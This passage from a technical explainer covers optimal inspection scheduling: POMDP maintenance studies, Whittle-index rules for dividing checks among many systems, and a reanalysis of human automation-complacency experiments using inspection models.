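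Morato and colleagues then applied the same condition to the simpler rules, allowing a repair only after two detections in a row. In simulations, the extra cost over the POMDP fell from 31 to 14 per cent for the equal-interval rule and from 32 to 7 per cent for the threshold rule. The best equal interval also fell from 11 years to five. So more than half of the POMDP's advantage came from inspecting again before repairing. The paper acknowledges that an experienced operator might have guessed this.

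When there were two kinds of inspection and two kinds of repair to choose from, the best simple rule cost 11 per cent more than the POMDP. That rule used the probability of failure to decide when to inspect and the expected crack size to decide when to repair, so it already used much of the information in the belief.

Zhang and colleagues found smaller differences in 64 simulated cases. The visible component in their machine has six grades of wear, and the hidden one either works or has failed. In every period, a free signal indicates the hidden component's state and is correct 70 or 80 per cent of the time. One rule is to replace the hidden component whenever the belief that it has failed passes a fixed level, and otherwise to plan for the visible component alone. This costs 1.87 per cent more than the POMDP on average and 3.65 per cent more at most. Fixing a threshold for each component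 costs 3.29 per cent more on average. Ignoring the influence of one component on the other costs 2.39 per cent more on average according to the paper, but the breakdown of the same results implies about 0.6 per cent.

These simple rules do well partly because they still use the belief, which already combines all the signals. The study has no paid checks, so its results are more relevant to when to repair than to when to check. Still, its small gaps suggest that most of the benefit comes from tracking the belief, and that a rough rule for acting on it may be good enough.

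Both studies flatter the POMDP in one respect. The simulated machines behave exactly as its inputs describe, and no real machine does.

### What the calculation requires

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou note that solving a POMDP exactly has PSPACE complexity. In practice, computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Arabneydi and Aghdam write that even finding a nearly optimal solution is intractable in general, so they relied on the special structure of perfect checks.

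Modern solvers save time by computing V only at a sample of the beliefs the checker could reach. They can handle thousands of states and hundreds of actions and observations. For the 14,880-state model, one such solver took less than a second on a desktop processor to beat the simpler rules. Large installations still have too many states for this method: ten components with five grades of wear each have almost ten million joint states. For such systems, Andriotis and Papakonstantinou train a separate neural network for each component that chooses actions based on beliefs about the whole system. This produces a good policy, but not one guaranteed to be the best.

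For a single pump, getting the inputs is harder than doing the computation. The square-root rule needs c, k and λ. A POMDP also needs the probability of every observation in every state and, if there are several grades of wear, the probability of moving between each pair of grades. Even Zhang and colleagues' smallest example, a bearing with three grades and a gear that either works or has failed, can require 14 separate probabilities and eight costs. They estimated the probabilities from 200 simulated histories of 50 periods each. The expected cost calculated from these estimates was 2.75 per cent higher than that calculated from the true values. Few owners have 200 complete histories of the same machine, and Hofmann and Tashman point out that most machines on record have not failed yet.

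Ordinary inspection records are enough to estimate the failure rate. Ross shows that if checks always come n periods after the system was last known to be working, the estimated chance of failure per period is 1 minus the nth root of the share of checks that find it working. If 98 of 100 checks at 20-hour intervals find a pump working, the estimate is 0.00101 per hour. With only two failures, the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but that would raise the cost of a fixed schedule by only about 6 per cent.

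The likelihood ratio of a clue is harder to estimate, because it depends on how often working systems produce the same clue. A log that mentions noises only when someone then found a failure can't supply that rate, and neither can an operator who remembers only those occasions. In the noisy pump example, 10 of every 11 noises come from a working pump.

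## How should one person divide checks among many systems?

So far, each system has had its own checker. But when one person looks after ten pumps and can check only one an hour, checking one pump delays the checks on the other nine. The main drawback of a check is then the harm those nine may cause in the meantime.

These are called bandit problems, after the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. In the classic version, a gambler plays one of several machines at a time, and the machines not being played do not change. Gittins and Jones showed in the 1970s that the gambler can score each machine using only its own state, and that always playing the machine with the highest score is optimal. An unchecked pump, however, may fail at any moment. In 1988 the mathematician Peter Whittle introduced "restless" bandits, which keep changing while nobody attends to them, and proposed a score for them too.

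### From a limit on checks to a price

Suppose there are N systems and the checker can make M checks per period. In principle, all the systems together form one large POMDP, but it soon gets out of hand. If each of ten pumps can be in any of 100 conditions, there are 10²⁰ combinations to consider. Niño-Mora (2023), in *Markovian restless bandits and index policies*, describes how Whittle avoided this. In terms of costs and checks, the construction has five steps:

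1. Relax the limit. Instead of exactly M checks in every period, require M per period on average. The checker may now check three pumps in one hour and none in the next two. Every schedule that met the old limit also meets the new one, so the lowest cost under the relaxed limit is at most the true minimum.
2. Replace the limit with a price. Charge q for each check, and adjust q until a checker who minimises the total cost, charges included, makes M checks per period on average. In mathematical terms, q is a Lagrange multiplier.
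3. Split the problem. With a price in place of a limit, a check on one pump no longer uses up a check that another pump needed. The large problem falls apart into N small ones, each of which asks when to check a single system if a check costs q.
4. Score each state. For every state a system can be in, find the price at which checking it now and leaving it are equally good. This price is the Whittle index.
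5. Restore the limit. In each period, check the M systems with the highest indices.

Whittle's original model gives the checker a subsidy for leaving a system alone, rather than charging for checks. *Some Indexable Families of Restless Bandit Problems* (Glazebrook, Ruiz-Hernandez and Kirkbride, 2006) points out that both versions lead to the same decisions.

The first four steps solve the relaxed problem exactly, provided that the scores in step 4 make sense. Step 5 is a rule of thumb. A high index means that checking the system is worth a lot, so it is reasonable to check that system first, but the construction does not prove that this is the best choice under the original limit.

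Step 4 makes sense only if each state has a single price at which the decision changes. This condition, called indexability, means that as q rises, the set of states in which it is best to leave the system alone can only grow, from no states when checks are heavily subsidised to every state when they are very expensive.

Indexability can fail when one check saves later ones. Suppose that checking a machine today stops production, at a loss of 1, and that waiting until the weekend avoids this loss but requires three checks instead of one. If each check costs 0.2, checking today costs 1.2 in total and waiting costs 0.6, so it is better to wait. If each check costs 1, checking today costs 2 and waiting costs 3. The higher price makes checking today the better choice, so the machine is not indexable.

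### The index of a system that fails silently

A short calculation gives the index for the simplest hidden failure. Suppose a system has a constant hazard rate λ and a loss rate k, and the checker repairs any failure immediately and at no extra cost, so every check leaves the system working. Then all that matters about its state is τ, the time since the last check.

If the checker pays q per check and checks at intervals of τ, each interval costs q plus the expected loss from undetected failure. At a time t after a check, the system has failed with probability 1 − e^(−λt), and adding this up over the interval gives an expected loss of k[τ − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ]. The average cost per hour is therefore

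g(τ) = {q + k[τ − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λ]}/τ

The checker should go on waiting as long as the expected loss in the next moment, k(1 − e^(−λτ)) per hour, is below this average. Once it reaches the average, any further wait pushes the average up. Setting the two equal and solving for q gives the price at which it is best to check at exactly τ, which is the Whittle index:

q(τ) = (k/λ)[1 − e^(−λτ)(1 + λτ)] ≈ kλτ²/2

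The approximation is good when λτ is small. The index starts at zero just after a check and rises steadily with τ, so a higher cost per check always means a longer wait, and the system is indexable. The index never exceeds k/λ, the loss from a failure that lasts one mean lifetime. If a check costs more than that, the checker should never make one.

A checker with time to spare does not need to rank the systems and should check each one when its index reaches c, the actual cost of a check. Setting the approximate index, kλτ²/2, equal to c gives τ = √(2c/(λk)), the square-root rule for a single system. With the usual figures (λ = 0.001 per hour, c = 1, k = 5), the exact index gives an interval of 20.1 hours, the same as the earlier result for a system that goes back into service after repair.

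### Two systems that compete for a check

Suppose system A is the pump with these figures, last checked 20 hours ago. System B was last checked 12 hours ago. It fails a tenth as often as A, but an hour of undetected failure costs 20 times as much.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate per hour (λ) | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Loss rate per hour (k) | 5 | 100 |
| Hours since last check (τ) | 20 | 12 |
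| Probability of failure by now | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| Expected loss per hour at this moment | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Whittle index | about 1.0 | 0.72 |

A has the higher index and gets the check, although B currently has the higher expected loss. For small λτ, the index is half the current expected loss multiplied by the hours since the last check. The hours matter because they indicate how long the benefit of a check will last. After a check, B's expected loss returns to 0.12 within 12 hours, while A's takes 20 hours to return to 0.10.

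The ranking assumes that many other systems are also waiting, so that a check is worth about as much as these indices. If a check is worth 0.9, A was due for one about an hour ago and B won't be due for more than another hour. If A and B were the only systems and the checker made one check an hour, both would be checked almost at once, and the lasting benefit of a check would hardly matter. Starting with B would then lose about 0.02 less, so the index rule is not exactly optimal even in this small case, though the error is trivial.

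A checker who hears or sees something between checks can use the same index, replacing the time since the last check with p, the probability that the system has failed. The index becomes (k/λ)[p + (1 − p)ln(1 − p)], or about kp²/(2λ) when p is small. If B makes a noise that is ten times as likely from a failed system as from a working one, p rises from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent and the index rises about a hundredfold, from 0.72 to 71. B then becomes the next system to check. The hazard rate, λ, is in the denominator because a system that rarely fails keeps working for longer after a repair, so at the same p and loss rate, k, a system with a tenth of the hazard rate has ten times the index.

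### How often each system gets a check

In the long run, the index rule checks each system roughly when its index reaches a common level q. Setting kλτ²/2 = q gives an interval of τ = √(2q/(kλ)), so the number of checks per hour is proportional to √(kλ). Each system's share of the checks is its √(kλ) divided by the sum of √(kλ) over all systems. B should therefore get about 1.4 times as many checks as A.

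Two simpler rules give different shares. Under round robin, the checker takes the systems in turn and checks each equally often. Under the myopic rule, the checker always goes to the system with the highest expected loss at that moment, about kλτ, so each system's number of checks is proportional to kλ, without the square root.

Suppose someone has ten pumps and can make one check an hour. Nine are like system A. The tenth also fails once in 1,000 hours on average, but each hour of undetected failure costs 500 instead of 5.

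| Rule | Interval for the dangerous pump | Interval for each other pump | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittle index | 2 hours | 18 hours | 0.90 |
| Myopic | usually 1 hour | about 106 hours | 2.6 |
| Round robin | 10 hours | 10 hours | 2.7 |

Under the index rule, the checker visits the dangerous pump every other hour and the other nine in the hours between. The myopic checker visits almost nothing but the dangerous pump, while round robin visits it far too rarely, and both roughly triple the loss. If checks could happen at any time, the myopic rule and round robin would have the same loss for any set of systems, as long as λτ stayed small. That loss would be N∑kλ/(2M) per hour, where M is now the number of checks per hour, compared with (∑√(kλ))²/(2M) for the index rule.

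No schedule for these ten pumps can cost less than the minimum of the relaxed problem, which is also about 0.90 per hour. The index rule comes within about a third of one per cent of that minimum, so there is little room for improvement.

The price that brings the average down to one check an hour is also about 0.90. This is close to the cost of 1 in the single-pump examples, so one check an hour is about the right capacity for ten such pumps. If the same person has to look after forty pumps in the same proportions, still with one check an hour, the price rises sixteenfold and the best intervals become four times as long, or about 76 hours for an ordinary pump. A person who keeps to these intervals is doing the best that anyone could with one check an hour. An investigator who used the single-system formula would call that person complacent, because the formula gives an interval of 20 hours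 for the same pump, but the fault lies with whoever assigned the workload.

The shares do not depend on c, and they stay the same if every k or every λ is wrong by the same factor. An investigator therefore needs only the relative values of kλ to judge whether someone divided a given number of checks sensibly. Judging whether the person checked enough in total requires c.

The square-root rule also depends on failures staying in place until a check finds them. If a failure disappears after a time w, and checks are a longer time τ apart, the chance of catching it is w/τ. The number of failures caught then rises in proportion to the number of checks, until the checks are w apart. The best plan is to check the most important system once every w, then use any remaining checks on the next most important.

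### How close the rule comes to the optimum

Researchers don't expect to find a fast exact method for restless bandits in general. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. According to Niño-Mora, the problem is PSPACE-hard even if nothing about the systems is random. The index rule, by contrast, requires work that grows only in proportion to the number of systems.

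Whittle conjectured that as N and M grow in a fixed ratio, the index rule's cost per system approaches the lowest possible cost. Weber and Weiss showed in 1990 that this is not always true. *Multi-action restless bandit asymptotics*, a set of slides by Hodge and Glazebrook (2010), explains where the argument can fail. The relaxed problem costs no more than the best schedule, which costs no more than the index rule. As N grows, the difference per system between the relaxed problem and the best schedule vanishes, but indexability alone does not guarantee that the index rule's cost per system converges to theirs.

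Weber and Weiss found an extra condition that guarantees the index rule is asymptotically optimal. With thousands of identical systems, chance averages out, and a differential equation describes how the share of systems in each state changes under the rule. The condition is that these shares settle at the same equilibrium from every starting point. If they can cycle forever, the rule may not be asymptotically optimal.

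The condition always holds for systems with two states. Weber and Weiss (1991) proved it for three in *Addendum to 'On an Index Policy for Restless Bandits'*. The shares of systems in the three states add up to one, so two of them determine the third and the motion can be drawn on a plane. Bendixson's test then rules out any closed loop. With four states, the motion is three-dimensional and the test does not apply. Weber and Weiss had already found a counterexample with four states, though the loss in it was very small. Hodge and Glazebrook describe Whittle's conjecture as false, "rarely and by very little".

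Gast, Gaujal and Yan (2020) proved in *Exponential Convergence Rate for the Asymptotic Optimality of Whittle Index Policy* that, when the condition holds, the rule's performance converges to the optimum exponentially fast as the number of systems grows, except in a singular case.

These theorems are of limited help to a person with ten pumps. They concern large numbers of systems, and a pump that fails silently has a different state for every possible time since its last check, not just two or three. If the pumps are identical, the index rule is round robin, because it always checks the pump that has waited longest, and equal intervals are also optimal. Villar (2015), in *Indexability and Optimal Index Policies for a Class of Reinitialising Restless Bandits*, found something similar in a model of surveillance. In that model, the Whittle rule is a form of round robin and is optimal even when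 the targets differ, while the myopic rule does significantly worse. But the states deteriorate while the observer attends to them and reset when left alone, so the result does not apply to pumps.

If a system is not indexable, a planner can still use a related index that Bertsimas and Niño-Mora derived from a linear programme. Niño-Mora also describes an algorithm by Guha and colleagues that is guaranteed to achieve nearly half of the best possible reward for a class of problems that includes hidden two-state systems. This guarantee is weak compared with the results of most simulations, but it holds even in the worst case.

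### Which maintenance problems are indexable

Whittle wrote in 1988 that no simple sufficient conditions for indexability were known. There is still no general test, but mathematicians have settled the question for many maintenance problems, one family at a time.

The most useful result for silent failures comes from Glazebrook and colleagues, who study machines that deteriorate at random and cost more to run as they do. An intervention returns a machine to its pristine state, at a cost that may depend on how worn it was. They prove that every such machine is indexable, whatever the pattern of deterioration. Their proof uses the cost of one cycle from repair to repair, which is much like g(τ) above except that later costs count for less. A silently failing pump fits the model if we treat the time since the last check as its wear and the expected loss from undetected failure as its running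 cost. The result therefore covers ageing pumps as well as those with a constant hazard rate, as long as a check makes them as good as new. They also tested the rule on 8,000 numerical problems and report very strong performance.

Repairs don't always make a machine as good as new. Ruiz-Hernández, Pinar-Pérez and Delgado-Gómez (2020), in *Multi-machine preventive maintenance scheduling with imperfect interventions*, allow for repairs that leave a machine partly worn, for instance because of a faulty part or an undetected defect. They prove that this problem is also indexable and give formulas for the index in some special cases. In their model, the manager always knows how worn each machine is, for example from condition monitoring, so the problem is choosing which machine to repair, not which to inspect.

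*Two families of indexable partially observable restless bandits and Whittle index computation* (Akbarzadeh and Mahajan, 2021) studies the problem without that knowledge. In one example, a company has n machines and fewer service workers, and cannot see a machine's condition without sending someone. Since a new machine is fairly cheap, the worker replaces the old one. The new machine may have manufacturing faults, and the worker may or may not be able to tell. Akbarzadeh and Mahajan prove that the machines are indexable in both cases. If the worker learns nothing about the new machine, the index has a closed formula. Otherwise, they compute it with an algorithm.

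They then compared the index rule with the myopic rule on simulated maintenance problems. In small systems, where they could compute the optimum, the index rule came close to it. In large systems, it did better than the myopic rule. The ten-pump example shows why one would expect this. A myopic checker ignores how long the benefit of a visit will last, which leads to large losses when the machines differ widely. With only A and B to look after, the myopic rule would do just 3 per cent worse than the best division of checks.

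All these models also assume that the systems fail independently and that the checker can move freely from one to the next. Glazebrook and colleagues proved indexability for some problems with a penalty for switching, and found that the index rule performed very well in 11,000 numerical tests. But the projects in that part of their paper do not change while nobody works on them, so the results do not cover a person who must walk between pumps that may fail in the meantime.

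### Checks that give doubtful answers

Indexability is harder to prove if a check can leave the checker unsure of the system's state. *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (Niño-Mora, 2026) studies systems that are either good or bad and change at random whether or not anyone looks. A successful test proves that the system is good, but a failed test is inconclusive because good systems sometimes fail too. For example, a reply to a heartbeat check shows that a remote device is alive, while silence may mean only that a message got lost.

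Earlier proofs for such systems required steep discounting. One of them works only if a loss in the next period counts for at most half as much as the same loss now. With hourly periods, a loss one day ahead would then count for less than a ten-millionth of the same loss today. It would be unreasonable for a plant manager to discount losses this steeply, so these proofs have little relevance to real monitoring.

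Niño-Mora proves the conditions for indexability in several cases without such restrictions. In the remaining case, a numerical search over a wide range of parameters found no violation, which is good evidence but not a proof. A rule based on the computed index usually did better than the standard alternatives, often by a wide margin. However, it was sometimes far from the bound given by the relaxed problem, and experiments with two types of system gave no sign that it becomes optimal as the number of systems grows. The rule may be poor, or the relaxed problem may be so much easier than the real one that no rule could come near its optimum.

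Systems with more than two hidden states are also difficult, because the boundary between the beliefs at which to check and those at which to wait is an unknown curve, not a single threshold. *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits* (Meshram, Krishna and Kaza, 2026) gives conditions under which a system with three hidden states is indexable if a check reveals the state perfectly. These conditions can hold even when the future counts almost as much as the present. In the paper's simulations, the index rule did better than the myopic rule and round robin.

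Liu and Jia (2026), in *From Relaxed Indexability to Exact Indexability*, approximate the unknown curve instead. They compare checking with waiting over the next t periods only, and derive an index from that comparison. If the system is indexable, the error in the index shrinks at least as fast as βᵗ, where β is the weight on costs one period later. They tested 2,715 three-state systems and measured the error against the index for t = 15. At t = 1, the error was below 0.022 in 95 per cent of cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. At t = 8, it was below 0.0009.

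The guarantee is weak for a patient checker, because with β = 0.9999, raising t from 0 to 8 lowers βᵗ by less than 0.1%. The approximation seems to be much better than the guarantee implies. In an example with three systems and the same β, looking two periods ahead was enough to rank the systems correctly, which is all the rule requires.

The index is a single number, so it works best when the only choice is whether to check. But an operator may be able to choose between a glance at the panel and a full test. In *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, Meshram and Kaza (2025) consider systems with several hidden states and more than two possible actions. They conclude that the Whittle index is too hard to apply there without strong assumptions, and use Lagrangian relaxation to calculate bounds and simpler rules.

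### Learning which systems fail most

A checker who does not know the failure rates has to estimate them while doing the job. Regret measures how much more this checker loses than someone who knew the rates from the start. Niño-Mora's review has separate sections on methods that limit regret and on reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. One popular method, Q-learning, estimates the value of each action in each state directly from experience, without a model of the system. It requires a record of the loss from each decision, but when a failure is silent, the checker learns of the loss only at the next check, if at all.

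In an ordinary bandit problem, the gambler learns about a machine only by playing it, and so has to try unpromising machines now and then in case they are better than they look. A checker has less need to do this when silent failures persist, because a pump that fails between checks is still broken at the next one. If every check leaves the pump working, checking every τ hours provides λτ/(e^(λτ) − 1) times as much information (Fisher information, the standard statistical measure) about the failure rate λ as constant watching would. For a pump that fails on average once in 1,000 hours, this is 99 per cent with a check every 20 hours, 95 per cent with a check every 100 hours and 58 per cent with a check every 1,000 hours.

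Extra checks made only to learn the failure rate, λ, are therefore mostly wasted. Learning is slow because failures are rare. A checker needs about 25 failures to estimate λ with a standard error of 20 per cent. One such pump takes nearly three years to fail that many times, but ten pumps known to share the same rate produce 25 failures between them in about 15 weeks.

Errors in estimating λ do limited damage. If the checker overestimates every λ by the same factor, the shares don't change. If two pumps are identical but the checker thinks one fails four times as often as the other, the pump thought to be less reliable gets two thirds of the checks instead of half, and the expected loss is 12.5 per cent higher than with an equal split.

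When failures disappear, however, the gambler's dilemma returns. Suppose an operator looks at one gauge every 15 seconds and another every 60 seconds, and both show equally many abnormal readings, each lasting 10 seconds. The operator catches two thirds of them on the first gauge and one sixth on the second, and so sees four times as many on the first. An operator who trusts these counts will look at the first gauge even more, and the next counts will seem to confirm that decision. To correct for this, the operator can divide each count by the chance of catching a failure, or sometimes look more often at the neglected gauge.

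### Watching wild animals with a limited battery

*Optimal Threshold Type Policies for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (Krishna, Meshram and Kaza, 2026) applies the theory to wildlife monitoring. Sensors spread over a large, remote area detect endangered species and warn of animals that might damage crops or walk in front of trains. Because battery power, bandwidth and data processing are limited, only some sensors can be on at any time. Each location has a hidden level of activity or threat that keeps changing while its sensor is off, and the controller must decide which locations to look at.

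A checker who finds a broken pump repairs it and can then safely leave it for a while. But a controller who finds animals near a railway line has a reason to look there again soon, because looking doesn't make them go away. The controller therefore has to rank locations by what the last look revealed as well as by how long ago it was.

A simple rule is to switch on a sensor when the threat at its location is high enough. Krishna and colleagues prove that this rule is right for several levels of threat if each step up in threat adds enough to the immediate value of a look. The rule needs proof because a higher threat raises both the value of looking now and the value of waiting to look later, so the difference between them need not rise. The paper uses no field data, and a threshold rule is only a step towards indexability, so the paper does not yet give a park manager a tested schedule.

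Meshram and colleagues describe a public health programme that used a restless bandit to choose which members of a population to call. The model had two states, one for people who were keeping to the programme and one for people who were not. According to their report, field trials showed that the model was effective. But such a call both collects information and gives counselling, so some of the benefit may have come from persuading people. The trials therefore do not show how much someone who only checks would gain from better timing alone.

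## What do these models say about the complacency experiments?

Much of the experimental evidence for complacency comes from a flight simulation in which one person steers an aircraft, manages its fuel and watches four gauges that automation normally resets. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do this for four half-hour sessions. The automation corrected a constant share of malfunctions for some people, either high or low, while for the rest the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

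After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were detecting far fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. On average, they caught 33 per cent, against 82 per cent for the other group. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and the reliability of the automation made no difference.

An inspection model would predict the single-task result. With nothing else to do, participants give up almost nothing by looking at the gauges, so it is worth continuing to look however rare the failures are. The gap between 33 and 82 per cent is harder to interpret, because the experimenters counted detections and had no precise record of when participants looked at the gauges. They watched participants' eyes informally on video and saw no systematic difference between the groups.

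### A replication with an eye tracker

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, repeated the experiment and recorded where people looked, 30 times a second. They trained 24 newcomers for ten minutes and split them into four groups of six. For one group, the automation corrected a constant 87.5 per cent of malfunctions, and for another, a constant 56.25 per cent. For the other two groups, it alternated between these rates every ten minutes, starting with the high rate for one group and the low rate for the other.

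The group with constant, highly reliable automation detected the smallest share of failures. The scarcity of failures alone does not explain this, because the group with alternating automation caught more even in the ten-minute blocks when its automation was also 87.5 per cent reliable and both groups faced two failures.

One result differed from the 1993 experiment, in which people whose automation had constant reliability did about equally badly whether that reliability was high or low. In the replication, people whose automation had constantly low reliability did about as well as the groups whose automation alternated between high and low. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that their procedure differed in some way from the original, since they could not obtain every detail of it.

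The eye tracker showed that the people with highly reliable automation left longer gaps between looks at the gauges. Their gaps grew over the first three blocks (the first half-hour) and then shrank towards those of the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to set in after long experience of good automation, because these people improved with experience.

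That argument has two weaknesses. The statistical test for whether the groups changed differently over time was not significant, so the shrinking gaps in this one group could be partly due to chance. The argument also relies on the older idea of complacency as a state people gradually sink into. In Moray's sense, someone who checks too seldom for half an hour is complacent during that time, even if they check properly afterwards.

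### An optimum that does not depend on reliability

The same two researchers calculated how often a person should look in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. In their model, a person makes one-second looks at one task at a time, so the looks per second at the gauges, the aircraft and the fuel can add up to at most one. Each task has a cost between 0 and 1:

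- for the gauges, the share of automation failures that the person misses
- for the aircraft, the share of time it spends outside its rectangle
- for the fuel, the share of time the level is out of range

The best way to divide one's looks is the one with the lowest total cost.

Bagheri and Jamieson ran a pilot study to find out how each cost depends on how often a person looks. People looked in time with a metronome. The study measured each cost at three rates and fitted a smooth curve to it, which falls from 1 for a person who never looks to 0 for one who looks every second. The fuel curve is the least certain because only three people supplied the data and their results varied widely, since success depends heavily on how a person uses the pumps.

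At both levels of reliability, the best strategy is to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds. The gauges get 23.2 per cent of all looks with the more reliable automation and 22.8 per cent with the less reliable. The difference comes from fitting the two gauge curves separately.

The automation's reliability doesn't affect the best rate of looking, because the penalty for misses is the share of failures missed. Each miss adds a half to the penalty with the better automation, which fails twice in a block, and a seventh with the worse automation, which fails seven times. Failures come at random moments, so a given pattern of looking catches the same share of them on average in both cases, and the penalty curve is the same.

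Bagheri and Jamieson chose shares because the experimenters had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. They took this to mean that missing every failure is as bad as keeping the aircraft outside its rectangle for the whole block. This is a reasonable reading of the instructions, but it makes one miss count 3.5 times as much with the better automation as with the worse. A plant manager would rarely weigh failures that way, because a valve that sticks open does the same damage whether it is one of two failures that day or one of seven.

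Bagheri and Jamieson compared the eye movements with this optimum and found that three of the four groups had significantly worse strategies overall. All the groups tended to look too little at the aircraft and too much at the fuel. On the gauges alone, people with constant, highly reliable automation did significantly worse than the optimum, while the alternating groups did not.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear. The optimum assumes a person who never glances at the keyboard, so Bagheri and Jamieson treat it as a reference point that nobody could reach. The tests also count blocks rather than people, so the comparison for the group with highly reliable automation has 45 degrees of freedom, although the group had only six members. Blocks by the same person tend to be similar, so 46 blocks from six people contain much less information than 46 blocks from different people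 would. The difference between the groups is more convincing, because all the groups had the same keyboard and the same two other tasks.

The model has other simplifications that its makers acknowledge. It assumes people look at regular intervals, but they probably look at the fuel more often when a tank is close to its limit. It also leaves out the extra looks people make after changing a control, while they wait to see the effect.

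### The gauges as an inspection problem

None of these experimenters applied an inspection model to the gauges. The calculation here does so, and its assumptions and results are not theirs.

Suppose that failures arrive at random at a rate μ, that a miss costs L, and that a look always reveals a failure. Regular looks at intervals τ longer than the exposure window w catch a share w/τ of the failures. They save μLw/τ per unit of time and cost c/τ, so the net gain is

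(μLw − c)/τ

If μLw is greater than c, this gain rises as τ gets shorter, until τ equals w. Looking more often than that adds no benefit, because the operator already catches everything. If μLw is less than c, every look is a net loss. The operator should therefore look either once every w or never.

In the experiment, w is ten seconds, so looking once every w makes 60 looks in a ten-minute block. With the better automation, those 60 looks catch two failures, or one per 30 looks, so looking is worthwhile only if missing a failure is worse than making 30 looks. With the worse automation, 60 looks catch seven failures, so a miss only has to be worse than about 8.6 looks.

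If a miss is as bad as 100 looks, the operator should look every ten seconds with either kind of automation. This agrees with Bagheri and Jamieson that reliability need not matter, but for a different reason. If a miss is as bad as 20 looks, reliability matters, and the operator should look every ten seconds at the gauges with the worse automation and ignore the gauges with the better one. An experimenter would then record a detection rate of zero on the ignored gauges, even though the operator was monitoring optimally.

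Weighting the tasks equally favours looking at the gauges. Let V be the loss from failing completely at one task for a whole block. Sixty looks at the gauges save V, so each look saves V/60. Ten seconds with the aircraft outside its rectangle loses the same amount. Ignoring any effect on the fuel, a look every ten seconds is therefore worthwhile if it keeps the aircraft outside for less than ten seconds, which should be easy if a look takes one second. People who accepted the instructions but looked much less than once every ten seconds were checking too little.

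Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum of 4.3 seconds is much shorter than ten seconds, probably in part because their curve is smooth. With perfect, regular looks, the share of failures missed falls in a straight line as looks become more frequent, and reaches zero at one look every ten seconds. A smooth curve flattens gradually instead of stopping sharply at that point, so extra looks beyond it still reduce the share missed. Shorter gaps also make sense if a person sometimes looks at a gauge without taking in what it shows.

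### When looks come at random

People doing three jobs do not look at gauges like clockwork. They may look when the aircraft happens to be steady or a tank happens to be full. At the other extreme from regular looks, suppose that looks come at completely random moments, at a rate s. The chance that at least one falls within the time w is 1 − e^(−sw), and the net gain per unit of time is

μL(1 − e^(−sw)) − cs

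Each extra look now brings less than the one before, because it is more likely to fall on a failure that the operator has already caught. If μLw is greater than c, the best rate is

s = (1/w) ln(μLw/c)

At this rate, the operator misses a share c/(μLw) of the failures. The next table gives the results when one miss is as bad as 100 looks. The operator with alternating automation does not know which level applies, so they use the average number of failures.

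| Share of malfunctions corrected | Failures in 10 minutes | Looking pays if a miss costs more than | Best average gap (random looks) | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 2 | 30 looks | 8.3 seconds | 30% | 0.6 |
| alternating | 4.5 | 13.3 looks | 5.0 seconds | 13% | 0.6 |
| 56.25% | 7 | 8.6 looks | 4.1 seconds | 9% | 0.6 |
| none | 16 | 3.8 looks | 3.0 seconds | 4% | 0.6 |

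As automation improves, the best operator checks it less often and misses a larger share of its failures. An experimenter who reports detection rates would see a decline from 96 to 70 per cent, even though all four operators miss the same number of failures and those with better automation have more time for other work.

Experimenters have taken this pattern for complacency, and several results of the replication fit it. People with constant, highly reliable automation looked least and caught the smallest share of failures. People with alternating automation, who could not easily tell which reliability level applied, caught more in the blocks with two failures, as the table implies they should.

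The explanation predicts that, in the blocks with seven failures, people with constantly poor automation will catch slightly more failures than people with alternating automation, about 91 per cent against 87. Instead, they did worse in 11 of 12 blocks. The difference was not significant, and the predicted one is small, so this counts only mildly against the explanation.

The 1993 results fit the models badly. If people in that experiment also faced 16 malfunctions in each block and looked at random, catching 82 per cent with alternating automation is optimal when a miss is about 74 times as bad as a look. Catching 33 per cent with constantly poor automation is optimal only when a miss is about 13 times as bad. The instructions gave the second group no reason to treat a miss as less than a fifth as serious as the first group did. If both detection rates are accurate, something other than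 failure rates and the burden of looking reduced detection in the group with constantly poor automation. Complacency is one possible explanation, but Bagheri and Jamieson failed to reproduce this result, so the case for complacency rests partly on the least secure finding in the two experiments.

Bagheri and Jamieson questioned whether the gauges needed automation, since a person who looks at them every 4.3 seconds would catch almost every malfunction without it. They also suggested that less reliable automation might be better, because people who find failures more often have more reason to keep looking. They cited Jerison and Wing's 1963 argument that each detection reinforces the habit of looking.

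If every miss does the same damage, this suggestion is hard to accept. A person who never checks the better automation misses two failures in ten minutes. A person using the worse automation must catch at least five of the seven failures to do as well. Poor automation might still be useful in training, where a miss does no damage and practice at finding failures has some value.

### Failures that vanish and improve the record

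Operators in these experiments never learn which failures they missed, so they have to judge the automation from the failures they catch. Statisticians call such a record censored, and operators who check less often have less complete records.

This can lead an operator to look less and less often. Suppose again that a miss is as bad as 100 looks and that looks come at random. An operator with the better automation starts out correctly believing that there are two failures in ten minutes, and so looks every 8.3 seconds on average. At that rate, the operator catches 1.4 failures per block. If the operator takes 1.4 to be the true number, the best average gap between looks appears to be 11.8 seconds, which catches only 1.1. Further revisions lengthen the gap to 15.5 seconds, then 21.8, then 49. After that, the apparent failure rate is so low that looking no longer seems worthwhile.

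The same reasoning does little harm with the worse automation. The gap between looks settles at 4.2 seconds when it should be 4.1, because an operator who looks that often misses few failures and so has a nearly complete record. In this simple model, the operator stops looking at the better automation if a miss is less than 120 times as bad as a look, but stops looking at the worse automation only if it is less than about 34 times as bad. If the ratio is between 34 and 120, an operator whose only mistake is leaving out the failures they didn't see will stop checking the better automation, while still monitoring the worse automation almost perfectly.

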